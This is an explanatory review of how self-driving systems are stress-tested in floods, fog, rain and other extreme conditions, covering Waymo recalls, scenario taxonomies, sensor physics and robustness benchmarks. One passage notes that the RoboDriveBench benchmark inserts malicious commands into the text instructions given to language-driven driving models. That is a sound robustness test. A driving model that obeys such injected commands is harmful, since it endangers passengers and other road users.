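# Standardised benchmarks for stress-testing autonomous vehicles under extreme conditions: what exists and what is missing

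## What a stress test of a self-driving vehicle is meant to show

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, within stated limits, without a human driving. A stress test deliberately puts such a system into extreme conditions to find where it fails. Extreme conditions are rare or harsh states of the surroundings, the sensors or the traffic that make failure more likely. Companies and universities run many such tests, mostly to their own designs, so two studies can both report a weakness "in heavy rain" after testing quite different things. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as fragmented, with no current basis for judging what its methods contribute.

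On 20 April 2026 an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, came to a flooded 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and drove on. The flood washed the car into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026), and another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater in the city earlier that month. On 24 April Waymo's safety board decided on a recall. The company's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), states that the vehicle "may slow but not stop" when it detects a potentially untraversable flooded lane on a higher-speed road. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems, which The Next Web's *Waymo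 recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) took to be the company's whole US fleet.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could operate. NHTSA's acknowledgement of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), listed the final remedy as still under development. Nine days later an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. By September the company had updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust its navigation, and it reopened its San Antonio service, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

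A storm then hit San Francisco on 18 November. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reported that a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from the street and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere in the city said that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service that day (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). The press reports do not establish whether the new software caused the stops. Still, the failures in San Antonio and San Francisco call for different tests. The car on Oak Street would have passed a test that checked only whether it stayed out of the water, even though it blocked traffic. If a test checked only whether the software recognised floodwater, the car that ended up in the creek might well have passed.

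### What exactly is under test

Engineers usually divide an ADS into four parts. Perception turns the readings of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the car's surroundings. Prediction estimates how other road users will move. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns these into steering, braking and acceleration. Going by Waymo's filing, perception worked at least in part in San Antonio, and the problem was how the system responded to what it detected.

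A stress-test result can be component-level, meaning that it concerns one part of the vehicle, such as the share of pedestrians that perception detects in fog, or system-level, meaning that it concerns how the whole vehicle drives. The distinction matters because there is no fixed way to convert one kind of result into the other. Some newer systems are also harder to divide into parts. An end-to-end model is a neural network, or several trained together, that turns sensor data into a planned path or driving commands. It may produce few intermediate outputs to inspect, so testers must judge it mostly by how the vehicle drives.

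Testers also need to establish the operational design domain (ODD) before testing, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the makers intend the system to drive. Waymo's interim remedy in effect made the ODD smaller. Inside the ODD, a test measures how well the system drives. If the system leaves the ODD, it should recognise this and stop safely, preferably not in the last open lane, and a second kind of test checks whether it does. Both are worth running because a car can meet conditions that its makers have tried to exclude, as in Atlanta, where a car drove into water a month after Waymo had tightened its weather limits.

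Testers build their tests from scenarios. A scenario describes a road, its users, the conditions and how the situation develops over some seconds or minutes. Li and colleagues divide a scenario into a static part, with the road layout and the number of moving objects, and a dynamic part, with the sequence of those objects' positions and speeds. A rule that they call the oracle then classifies the outcome as a pass or a fail.

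A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with fixed rules and scores, so that people can compare different systems. A scenario library is a stored, searchable collection of scenarios, and it does not by itself specify how to score a system. Two teams could take the same flood scenario from the same library and publish failure rates that can't be compared, because one team counts any contact with the water as a failure and the other counts only a stranded car.

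Tests also differ in whether the system's actions affect what it encounters next. They do in a closed-loop test, which takes place in a simulator or on a track. In an open-loop test, the system runs on recorded data, which its output cannot change. Open-loop tests are cheap and easy to repeat exactly, but small errors cannot build up in them.

Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, show the problem on a small scale. They shrank a trained driving network to suit a cheaper computer, then ran the original and the shrunken versions through five simulated tasks, from plain lane following to a course with a stop sign and crossing pedestrians. They found that a network's actions could stay well within their tolerance for numerical agreement while its driving got worse. One shrinking method left the network unable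 to complete some of the tasks in which the car had to stop and then set off again. The car was a miniature robot with a top speed of 0.4 metres per second, and the stress was compression, not weather. But the mechanism is general, since a slightly wrong action puts any car in a slightly different place, where the next action starts from a different view.

Simulator studies usually report a success rate, which is the share of routes the system finishes without infractions, and a driving score, which is route completion reduced by penalties for infractions.

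### Three families of extreme condition

Extreme conditions can be grouped by where the problem starts. One group is harsh surroundings, such as the San Antonio flood, fog, snow or ice. Another is degraded or deliberately disturbed sensors, such as a camera with mud on its lens, a lidar that stops working, or a lidar that someone targets with a laser to create false readings.

The remaining category is rare traffic situations, which can occur in good weather with every sensor working. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because its robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses with flashing warning lights, according to The Next Web. A power outage in San Francisco the same year caused Waymo cars to stop in the middle of city streets, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Freeway construction zones led to another recall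 in June 2026, documented in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

These families of conditions overlap. Fog is part of the surroundings, but much of its harm is to cameras and lidar, and researchers often simulate it by altering sensor data. They usually call this kind of artificial degradation a corruption and mostly apply it at numbered severity levels. Conditions also combine, as when a car with a dirty camera meets a flooded road at night. Sorting them is still useful because the tester has to control something different in each family, such as the depth of the water, the kind of sensor fault, or the timing of other road users.

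Many existing methods leave much of this out. Li and colleagues study only "nominal" conditions, the standard ones for which developers design a system. They exclude equipment failures, malicious attacks and temporary construction sites, which they class as "non-nominal".

Systems that learn from data also face distribution shift in all three families. This is a difference between the situations developers train a model on and those it is tested on, and it arises here because most training data contains few examples of rare conditions. The generalisation gap is the drop in performance from familiar test cases to matched unfamiliar ones. The cases need to be matched because a system that fails in a fifth of foggy runs may have a problem with fog, or it may fail just as often in clear runs.

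### Why road mileage cannot replace stress tests

It might seem simpler to let a fleet drive and count what goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research institute RAND, worked out how far the fleet would have to go. Let r be a rate of deaths per mile, and suppose that every mile carries the same independent risk. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − r)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is no higher than r, a tester needs enough death-free miles to bring that chance down to 1 − C. Solving for n gives ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − r). For very small r, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so

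n = −ln(1 − C) / r

American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That distance comes from dividing about 3, the value for 95% confidence when no deaths occur, by the 2013 rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

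That distance is a lower bound because it assumes no deaths. By the same method, a single death raises it to about 435 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles to estimate its fatality rate to within 20%, again assuming that the rate equals the human one. This would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot demonstrate safety through test driving alone.

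Ten years later, the smallest of these distances is within reach. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is substantial evidence about everyday driving, but the formula applies to it less well than the similar totals suggest. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, points out that every software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience. The human baseline is also hard to establish, and companies have an incentive to compare their own low-risk driving with human averages that include high-risk conditions. Waymo's suspensions of service in storms are sensible, but they complicate this comparison because the company gathers few miles in the weather about which its record is least informative.

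Getting the same evidence for a rare condition takes far more driving. Suppose 0.1% of all miles are driven in dense fog. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate in fog is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles in fog without a death. That would take about 275 billion miles in total, roughly what all American drivers together cover in a month. With the same share of fog, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would include about 271,000 in fog. Even if nobody had died in those miles, that record could rule out only death rates above about 1,100 per 100 million miles, a thousand times the human average. The target may be too strict, since people presumably drive worse in fog too. But if the human death rate in fog were ten times the average, showing that the fleet was no worse would still take 27.5 billion miles.

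A stress test produces the fog instead of waiting for it. The same formula applies to runs, so about 300 foggy runs without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the system fails in fewer than 1% of such runs. Irfan and colleagues observe that testing by scenario has become the dominant response to the mileage problem. However, the 1% applies only to runs like those in the test. Turning it into a risk for passengers requires knowing how often such fog occurs and how closely the test resembles it. A stress test is therefore best seen as one part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo bases its judgement of readiness on a safety case and describes its mileage data as retrospective validation.

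A vehicle can fail a stress test without having a fault. A car at 40 mph needs roughly 23 metres to stop under hard braking on a dry road, so if a simulated pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, braking alone cannot prevent a collision. Li and colleagues call failing a vehicle on such a test false rejection, and they find that most methods built around critical situations generate scenarios that the vehicle under test could not possibly handle. The opposite error is false acceptance, where the test is so lenient that passing it means little. In their example, a car reaches a green light at a speed that lets it through without adjustment, so the test cannot distinguish careful driving from reckless driving.

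They also tested eight openly available driving systems to see whether a system that passes a hard case will also pass easier ones, as most testers assume. Most of the eight lacked both this consistency and a related kind. It is therefore risky to test a system only in the densest fog and assume that it can handle lighter fog.

### What a comparison needs

Suppose one system fails in 30% of flood runs in one study, and a different system fails in 10% in another. These results can show that the second system is better only if both studies used the same conditions, including the depth and extent of the water, the light, and the speed of approach. Waymo's defect concerned higher-speed roads, so a flood test at 20 mph might not have revealed it.

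The tests also have to measure the same thing. Driving into water, stopping in a live lane and failing to detect water are different failures, so a percentage for one cannot be compared with a percentage for another.

Finally, both studies have to disclose enough for an outsider to check these things and repeat the test: the software version, the sensors, the ODD, the pass rule, the number of runs and any discarded runs. Without that detail, a reader cannot know whether the difference between 30% and 10% comes from the systems or the floods.

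## Describing an extreme condition so that others can reproduce it

*SafeTRANS2024 ODD in AVs* (Shakeri, 2024) reports that Drive Pilot, a Mercedes-Benz system that drives itself on motorways at up to 60 km/h, hands control back to the driver in "heavy rain" and "heavy fog". Another laboratory can't reproduce the conditions from those words. According to *A review of Cerema PAVIN fog & rain platform*, by Liandrat, Duthon and colleagues, meteorologists define fog as tiny water droplets that cut visibility below 1,000 metres, while a French road standard treats fog as critical for safety below 400 metres. In the thinnest fog that meets the first definition, a camera sees a pedestrian 30 metres ahead almost as well as on a clear day, but when visibility is 10 metres it can't see the pedestrian at all.

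### What the ODD classifications settle

Most testers start from an operational design domain (ODD) classification, a standard list of the conditions that a maker should specify. Khastgir (2020) drew one up in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* for the British standards body BSI, which published it as PAS 1883. Its three branches are scenery (everything that doesn't move), environmental conditions (weather, airborne particles, light and radio connections) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). The international standard that followed, ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, 2023), has the same branches. BSI withdrew the original specification in March 2025, and PAS 1883 is now a guide to applying the international standard (BSI, *Operational design domain*, 2025).

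The 2020 text is precise about some conditions and vague about others.

| Condition | How PAS 1883 (2020) describes it | What a second laboratory would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | mm/h, with the period and area of the average | Drop sizes |
| Fog | Visibility in metres | Droplet sizes, and the effect at each sensor's wavelength |
| Snowfall | Light, moderate or heavy, with limits at 1 km and 0.5 km of visibility | How fast snow builds up on the sensors |
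| Light | Day above 2,000 lux, night below 1 lux | Strength and direction of any glare |
| Ice | The label "icy" | Friction |
| Flood | The labels "flooded roadways" and "standing water" | Depth and current |

The averaging period matters for rain because intensity changes quickly. Liandrat and colleagues cite a 1982 storm in France that averaged 200 mm/h over half an hour and 360 mm/h over its worst six minutes. Both figures are correct, but laboratory tests at these two intensities would be very different.

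Omitting the friction coefficient matters even more for ice. A car braking from speed v on a road with friction coefficient μ stops in a distance of v²/(2μg), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. From 50 km/h, that is about 49 metres if μ is 0.2 and 98 metres if μ is 0.1. Both values are plausible for ice, so two laboratories could correctly report an "icy road" even though their stopping distances differ by a factor of two. Friction also depends on the tyre and the temperature, so testers should measure it on the day of the test, using the test car's tyres, and report the friction coefficient, tyre and temperature.

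The flood labels would not have helped much in San Antonio, where the question was whether the water was too deep to cross. Khastgir gives the example of an automated vehicle trial in a London park. The trial's ODD allowed rain up to 10 mm/h and wind up to 15 m/s, but limited standing water only to "small depths". Users may add their own attributes, so a tester can specify a depth in centimetres, but nothing ensures that the next tester will add the same attribute or measure it at the same place.

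An ODD also contains no events. ISO's draft of the standard (2022) keeps the ODD separate from the scenario, which adds what other road users do, when they do it and what triggers their actions. Under the draft, testers must compare their scenarios with the ODD to see how much of it they cover. The draft also calls for some scenarios outside the ODD, which would usually include a car in deep floodwater.

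### From a phrase to a test case

PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated driving that ended in 2019, produced a widely used model that sorts the contents of a driving scene into six layers. Layer 1 is the road, layer 2 is signs, barriers and other fixed infrastructure, and layer 3 is temporary changes to the first two layers, such as roadworks. Layer 4 contains vehicles, people and other moving objects, layer 5 contains weather and light, and layer 6 contains digital information, such as messages sent between vehicles. The layers make it easier to build matched cases. For example, a tester can change only the fog in layer 5 and attribute the difference in driving to it.

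PEGASUS also used three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range, sometimes with a probability for each value. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value, which is necessary before anybody can run it. The ISO draft adds an "abstract" level, where the description is formal enough for a computer to read but doesn't yet have numerical ranges.

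Take a pedestrian who crosses a road in fog. The values below are only an illustration.

| | Functional | Logical | Concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Straight, one lane each way, dry | Lane width 3.0–3.75 m, friction 0.7–0.9 | 3.5 m, 0.8 |
| Fog | Dense | Visibility 50–200 m | 50 m, small droplets |
| Light | Daytime | 2,000–10,000 lux | 5,000 lux |
| Car | Approaches at moderate speed | 30–70 km/h | 50 km/h |
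| Pedestrian | Steps out from the right | Car 20–60 m away, walking speed 1–2 m/s | 30 m, 1.4 m/s |

Two teams could agree completely on the functional version and still run tests with little in common. The logical version is more useful to publish alongside the results because it shows which part of the range a team sampled and which it left out.

Writing down the ranges also shows which cases are impossible. At 50 km/h, a car that takes half a second to apply the brakes and then brakes hard needs about 21 metres to stop. With 30 metres available, the system has roughly two-thirds of a second to detect the pedestrian, which is demanding but fair. At 70 km/h with 20 metres available, braking can't prevent a collision even if detection is instant. Li and colleagues would count a failure in that case as a false rejection. The tester should remove such combinations from the logical scenario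 or report them separately.

### How much a camera and a lidar lose in fog

The visibility figure in the concrete scenario has an exact meaning. Liandrat and colleagues give the meteorological definition: the distance over which fog reduces the light in a parallel beam to 5% of its original strength. Let β be the extinction coefficient, the rate per metre at which fog removes light from the beam by scattering and absorption. After d metres the remaining share is exp(−βd). Setting this to 0.05 at distance V, the visibility, gives

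β = −ln(0.05) / V ≈ 3 / V

In daylight, the contrast of a dark object against the horizon shrinks by the same factor, exp(−βd). The lidar signal shrinks more, by exp(−2βd), because the light travels to the object and back. The values for a pedestrian 30 metres away, relative to 1 in clear air, are as follows.

| Visibility | β per metre | Camera contrast | Lidar return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
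| 200 m | 0.015 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Visibility in both fogs is well below the French 400-metre limit, and many people would call both heavy. A study that reports only "heavy fog" could therefore have used either, even though the camera keeps almost four times as much contrast in the thinner fog and the lidar gets back about fifteen times as much light.

Small errors in visibility also affect the lidar return. Cerema, the French public agency that runs the fog chamber Liandrat and colleagues describe, can hold visibility at a chosen value between 10 and 200 metres with an uncertainty of 10%. At a nominal 50 metres, visibility could actually be anywhere from 45 to 55 metres. The lidar return from the same pedestrian would be 0.018 at the lower visibility and 0.038 at the higher, so two runs with the same label could differ by a factor of two. At 200 metres, the same 10% changes the return by only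 about a fifth, so tests in dense fog need tighter control than tests in thin fog.

The lidar column uses the value of β for visible light, but β is often different at the lidar's wavelength. Experiments in the Cerema chamber showed that fog with a given visibility weakens some wavelengths more than others, and that the effect also depends on droplet size. The concrete scenario specifies the droplets because the chamber can produce fog with small droplets, as commonly forms over land, or larger ones, as forms over the sea. The camera column holds only for daylight. At night, light from the car's headlamps also crosses the fog twice, and the fog scatters some of it back into the lens.

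The chamber is 30 metres long. A second laboratory with a similar chamber could repeat the component-level part of the test, checking whether the sensors detect a pedestrian at almost the full distance in the example. It couldn't drive a car at 50 km/h inside, so it would need a track or a simulator for the braking.

### Why settings and levels don't convert into metres

Some studies state severity as a physical quantity, such as visibility in metres, rainfall in mm/h, friction coefficient or illuminance in lux. Others give a simulator setting or a corruption level from 1 to 5, neither of which has an agreed conversion into physical quantities.

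In CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, fog density and rain are each set on a unitless scale from 0 to 100. The contrast lost at 30 metres with a fog setting of 60 depends on the rendering software, its version and other settings, such as the distance at which the fog begins. A tester can calibrate the fog setting by placing a dark target at several distances, measuring its contrast in the simulated images, fitting the extinction coefficient β and converting it into a visibility. This is simple to do, but the result applies only to that version and those settings. It doesn't apply to the simulated lidar, which may calculate fog by a different method or ignore it.

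Corruption levels may have no conversion to physical units. Researchers choose the levels so that the images get steadily worse, and some artificial fogs put much the same haze over near and far objects. Suppose such a haze halves the contrast everywhere in the picture. Solving exp(−3d/V) = 0.5 gives V ≈ 4.3d. The haze is then equivalent to a visibility of 43 metres for a car 10 metres away and 433 metres for a car 100 metres away, so no single visibility describes the whole image. Researchers can avoid this by applying the formula to each pixel's distance with a chosen β and publishing β next to the level. Even then, level 3 for fog and level 3 for rain would not be comparable.

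Part of the cause is that simulator makers have had few standard definitions of weather to work from. Connected Places Catapult, a UK innovation agency, and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, interviewed companies about sensor testing. Their report, *Performance Testing for Sensors in Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), found that there were no standard definitions of weather types for sensor testing, apart from some Met Office definitions for rain, so simulators had no defined characteristics for different weather.

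### The UK's sensor-testing framework

NPL and the Met Office, the UK's weather service, received government funding to fill this gap. *Proof of Concept Study* (Jones, Dudley and colleagues, 2020) describes the plan. Testers would measure the weather in detail, including the sizes of raindrops and fog droplets. They would point each sensor at reference targets with known properties and record a common set of performance figures, such as maximum range, noise, and the probabilities of detecting a target and of a false alarm.

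Jones and colleagues mainly recommend linking tests that laboratories usually run separately. A sensor would go from a calibration laboratory without weather to a chamber with artificial rain and fog, and then to an outdoor site with full weather instruments. Simulations and whole-vehicle tests would use the results. Taking the same reference sensors to several sites, and using calibration traceable to national standards, would make the measurements comparable. Jones and colleagues also want access to a sensor's raw signal, before any software identifies objects in it, so that if a car misses a pedestrian in the rain, engineers can tell whether the sensor or the software is at fault.

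They calculated the ranges of an assumed lidar and radar to show why combining sites is useful. In steady, idealised rain of 100 mm/h, the lidar's maximum range falls from 110 to 70 metres and the radar's from 250 to 140 metres. In natural showers with the same nominal rate, the lidar's range varies between 66 and 78 metres and the radar's between 128 and 158 metres. A simulator needs data on both the steady case, which a chamber can repeat, and this variation, which only outdoor measurements show.

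The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory's *Assessing the ODD of AV perception sensors with confidence* (2024) combines drop sizes measured at the project's outdoor site in Cardington, Bedfordshire, and elsewhere in the UK with a theoretical model of how rain weakens the signal of a 77 GHz car radar. The calculated loss varied widely for a single rain rate, because a drop's effect on the signal depends strongly and unevenly on its size. These results suggest that even a rate stated with its period and area, as PAS 1883 required in 2020, doesn't determine how much signal the radar loses.

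On 20 October 2022, the lidar at Cardington observed three identical targets, 16, 53 and 69 metres away, through a downpour, then moderate rain and finally overnight fog. The weather was practically the same at all three targets, yet at times one target's signal rose while another's fell and the third's hardly changed. The Met Office and NPL attribute these differences to small details of viewing angle and of water on the surfaces, and they conclude that the weather parameters in current ODD classifications can't fully explain how a sensor behaves.

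One approach is to report uncertainty instead of adding more parameters. An operational design domain (ODD) limit of, say, 10 mm/h of rain is uncertain because the sensor may cope with one kind of rain at that rate and fail in another. The vehicle's estimate of the current rain rate is also uncertain, so a claim that the vehicle is within its ODD has to allow for both. This seems right for safety decisions, but it doesn't make studies easier to compare, because readers can't estimate the error when a study reports a rain rate without drop sizes.

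The framework is unfinished. The £960,000 contract for its third stage, the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles' *Sensor Assurance Framework Stage 3 (2023-25)*, aimed to turn the research into something developers and regulators could apply, and ended in March 2025. According to the Met Office's *How do autonomous vehicles react to the weather?*, in 2024 the partners had about two years of Cardington data and planned a second site at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and a movable one. The movable site matters because Cardington gets no mountain rain and little snow. NPL's *Assured autonomy* still refers to the framework as something for the future, and neither partner appears to have published a complete version.

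Related work continued in Sim4CAMSens, a government-funded project that included NPL. It tested cameras, radar and lidar in laboratories and outdoors until June 2025 and used the data to build sensor models. Its partners have since won funding to extend the work, according to TechWorks' *Sim4CAMSens project final report* (2026). TechWorks' *Weather measurements for the winter test campaign* (2026), the team's account of its instruments, warns that a weather reading is strictly correct only at the instrument's position and at the moment it is taken. A test report should therefore state where the instruments stood in relation to the car and the target.

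### Night, rain and glare together

Bad conditions often occur together, and their effects don't simply add up. At night, a wet road reflects headlights, and drops on a lens spread the glare across the image. A camera might work in darkness, in rain or facing oncoming headlights, but fail when all three coincide. Khastgir advises developers to consider combined weather, but the 2020 specification contains no method for choosing the combinations.

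PAS 1883 defines night as less than 1 lux of ambient light, so a street lit to 10 lux at midnight doesn't count as night. Ambient light also doesn't measure glare, because headlights can blind a camera while the road around the car stays dark. For a test that combines darkness, rain and oncoming headlights, a tester would have to report at least the ambient light, the amount and angle of the light reaching the lens from the oncoming car, the rain rate and drop sizes, and whether the lens was wet.

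Testing five levels each of darkness, rain and glare requires 5³, or 125, combinations. Adding fog, wind and road friction at five levels each raises this to 5⁶, or 15,625. Supporting a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 failure-free runs for each combination, so covering them all would take about 4.7 million runs. Changing the hardware can mean repeating these runs. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) notes that a sensor needs retesting in rain and fog whenever its specifications change.

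Testers can leave out unrealistic combinations, such as dense fog in a gale, and choose the rest systematically. With six conditions at five levels, a suitable design needs only 25 combinations to include every pair of levels, and 125 to include every triple. The larger set is the better choice because the smaller one could miss a failure that occurs only when darkness, rain and glare coincide. Both sets are useful for finding weaknesses, but one run per combination gives almost no information about how often the system would fail.

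The order of events can matter too. Companies told Jones and colleagues that sensors need testing as the weather changes, not only in settled conditions. At Cardington, the lidar signal dropped at about 5 pm on that October day, probably because water condensed on the targets or the sensor as they cooled. To reproduce the drop, a second laboratory would need to know not only the rain and visibility at that moment, but also the temperatures over the preceding hours and when someone last wiped the lens.

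## Testing on recorded sensor data

Open-loop tests are cheap and repeatable, but they require recordings of extreme conditions. Testers obtain these by driving in bad weather, degrading clear recordings with software, or searching a fleet's logs for rare situations.

### Recordings made in real bad weather

ACDC, a dataset that Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool released in 2021, contains 4,006 street images divided almost evenly between fog, night, rain and snow. The team also drove the same roads in clear daytime weather and used satellite positioning to match each bad-weather image with a clear one from nearly the same spot. The traffic, the pedestrians and sometimes the season differ between the two images, so a drop in accuracy within one pair could have many causes. Over hundreds of pairs these differences should roughly cancel out, and a tester can attribute most of the average drop to the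 weather.

The usual task on ACDC is to label every pixel as road, car, person and so on. The score for each class is the area that the system labels correctly, divided by the area that either the system or the human annotator assigns to that class. Suppose a person covers 1,000 pixels and the system labels 800 pixels as person, 600 of them correctly. The two areas together cover 1,200 pixels, so the score is 600/1,200, or 50%. The average score across classes is called the mean intersection over union. When annotators labelled a foggy image, they could consult a clear image of the same scene, and they marked regions that remained unrecognisable. Networks trained on clear daytime images did much worse on ACDC, and night was the hardest condition.

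*Seeing Through Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2020) provides camera, lidar, radar and thermal camera data from about 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe. It includes about 12,000 labelled samples from the road and 1,500 from a fog chamber. A network that combined several sensors kept much of its performance in weather absent from its training data. The road scenes were not recorded again in clear weather, so a tester has to compare foggy scenes with different clear ones, which may also differ in road type and traffic. The chamber samples avoid this problem, but they show only a few staged scenes.

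Neither dataset has a category for flooded roads, sandstorms or black ice. DAWN, a 2020 collection of about 1,000 images, includes sandstorms but has no matched clear-weather images. ACDC files each image under one condition, so it has no category for combinations such as rain at night. Crews also rarely record the worst weather because they can't drive safely in it, and more driving won't easily remove this bias.

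### Artificial corruption

Software can add fog or blur to a recorded image, producing a pair of images that differ only in that change. The standard method comes from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severity levels, to a well-known set of photographs and measured how often image classifiers named the wrong object. Driving researchers then adapted the method. RoboBEV (Xie and colleagues, 2023) corrupts images from several car cameras at once and includes failed cameras and lost frames. Robo3D (Kong and colleagues, 2023) corrupts lidar data, and its corruptions include fog, snow and missing laser beams.

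These benchmarks have two main scores. The corruption error compares a system's errors with those of a fixed reference system, summed over the severity levels:

corruption error = (sum of the system's errors) / (sum of the reference system's errors)

The mean corruption error averages this over all the kinds of corruption, and lower is better. The resilience rate is the share of its own clear-weather score that a system keeps:

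resilience rate = (average score under corruption) / (score on clear data)

Here is an invented example with three levels of fog, where each score is the percentage of objects detected.

| | Clear | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Corruption error | Resilience rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 150/180 = 83% | 50/80 = 63% |
| Reference | 50 | 45 | 40 | 35 | 100% | 40/50 = 80% |

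If system A had a corruption error of 107% in snow, its mean over the two conditions would be 95%. System A detects more objects than the reference at every level of fog, but its resilience rate is much lower because its score without fog was higher. Reporting only the resilience rate could therefore favour the system that misses more pedestrians. Corruption errors from two studies are comparable only if both use the same reference system. Publishing the raw score at each level avoids both problems.

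*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboDriveBench, which tests planned paths instead of object detection. It applies 11 corruptions to 250 scenes from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. Six affect the sensors: darkness, brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur, each at three severity levels. The other five affect the text instructions that some newer driving models receive, for example by deleting words or inserting a malicious command. The stated total is 64,559 cases, which works out to nearly 5,900 frames per corruption.

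The benchmark measures how far the planned path lies from the recorded one and how often following it would cause a collision. It divides each result by the same model's result on clean data, then multiplies by 1 plus the share of cases in which the model gave no usable path. For UniAD, an end-to-end model, the collision measure reached 908% under motion blur, though Liao and colleagues attribute this figure to extreme weather. The worst weather result was 531%, for snow.

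UniAD's collision rate rose from 0.13% on clean data to 0.69% in snow and 1.18% with motion blur. OpenEMMA, a model that reasons in text and that the team rebuilt from its published description, scored about 100% in snow, the score for no degradation, because its collision rate was 0.58% both with and without snow. In darkness, UniAD had the lower collision rate (0.35% against 0.55%) but a far worse relative score (269% against 96%).

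The adjustment for missing paths is also too weak. Under malicious instructions, the team's own model, RoboDriveVLM, gave no usable path in 2,916 cases, about half of the total. Its collision rate in the remaining cases was 0.10%, lower than the 0.14% on clean data, probably because many of the hardest cases were among those without a path. The formula turned this into a ratio of 101%, almost the same as with no corruption. Even if a model failed to produce a path in nearly every case, the adjustment would at most double its ratio. Testers should report missing paths separately, because failing to produce a path is itself a driving failure.

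Liao and colleagues also found that adding lidar and radar helped in fog. The camera-only version's average path error rose from 0.43 to 0.62 metres, while the version with all three sensor types rose only from 0.39 to 0.41. This result depends on how strongly the software degraded the lidar, which can lose more signal than a camera in real dense fog. The team applied the weather corruptions to the cameras and lidar but not to the radar, and it is impossible to tell from a severity level whether the simulated fog was equally dense for the cameras and the lidar.

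### Raising the intensity until detection fails

Tests at fixed severity levels show how often a detector fails at each level, but not where between the levels it begins to fail. To find that point, Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, record what the detector finds in a clear image, then add fog in steps of 2.5% of the software's maximum. They stop at the first step where the detector reports a different kind of object or places it too far from its original position. The average of these stopping points over all images is the average first failure coefficient, and a higher value means the detector tolerates more fog before failing.

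They tried this on 100 images with four openly available detectors and seven conditions.

| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow | Average of all seven conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 70% | 62% | 37% | 72% |
| YOLOv11s | 61% | 40% | 15% | 44% |
| YOLOv5s | 59% | 39% | 19% | 43% |
| Detectron2 | 54% | 40% | 13% | 40% |

Pettersen and Zhu suggest using such values to set operating limits, which would make Faster R-CNN dangerous to rely on above 70% fog. That limit seems far too high. The 70% is an average, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points between images. If the failure points are spread roughly symmetrically, the detector has already failed on about half of the images at 70% fog. If the spread is bell-shaped, about a sixth would fail before 52%. A safety limit should come from the low end of the distribution, and it would still need to be converted from the software's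 fog percentage into metres of visibility.

The method also compares the detector's output with its own output on the clear image, so it doesn't count a failure when the detector misses the same pedestrian in both the clear image and fog. Testers can fix this by starting only from images in which the detector's clear-weather output is correct.

The snow results may reflect the image filters more than the detectors. When the snow setting went from 0 to 2.5%, the confidence of all four detectors dropped sharply, then recovered gradually as the snow got heavier. Rain caused sudden drops at about 40% and 60%. Pettersen and Zhu attribute the drops to the filters, since unrelated detectors are unlikely to share the same weakness at the same setting. A detector could therefore "first fail" because of an abrupt change in the filter's output, while the snow setting is still low.

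The recovery also affects how to search for the threshold. If a detector that fails at one intensity always failed at higher ones, a tester could find the threshold in about six steps, instead of up to 41, by repeatedly halving the range. Pettersen and Zhu are right not to assume this and to use a slower search. But if a detector can fail and then recover at a higher intensity, its first failure doesn't cleanly separate safe weather from unsafe weather, so it would be better to run all the steps and publish the whole curve.

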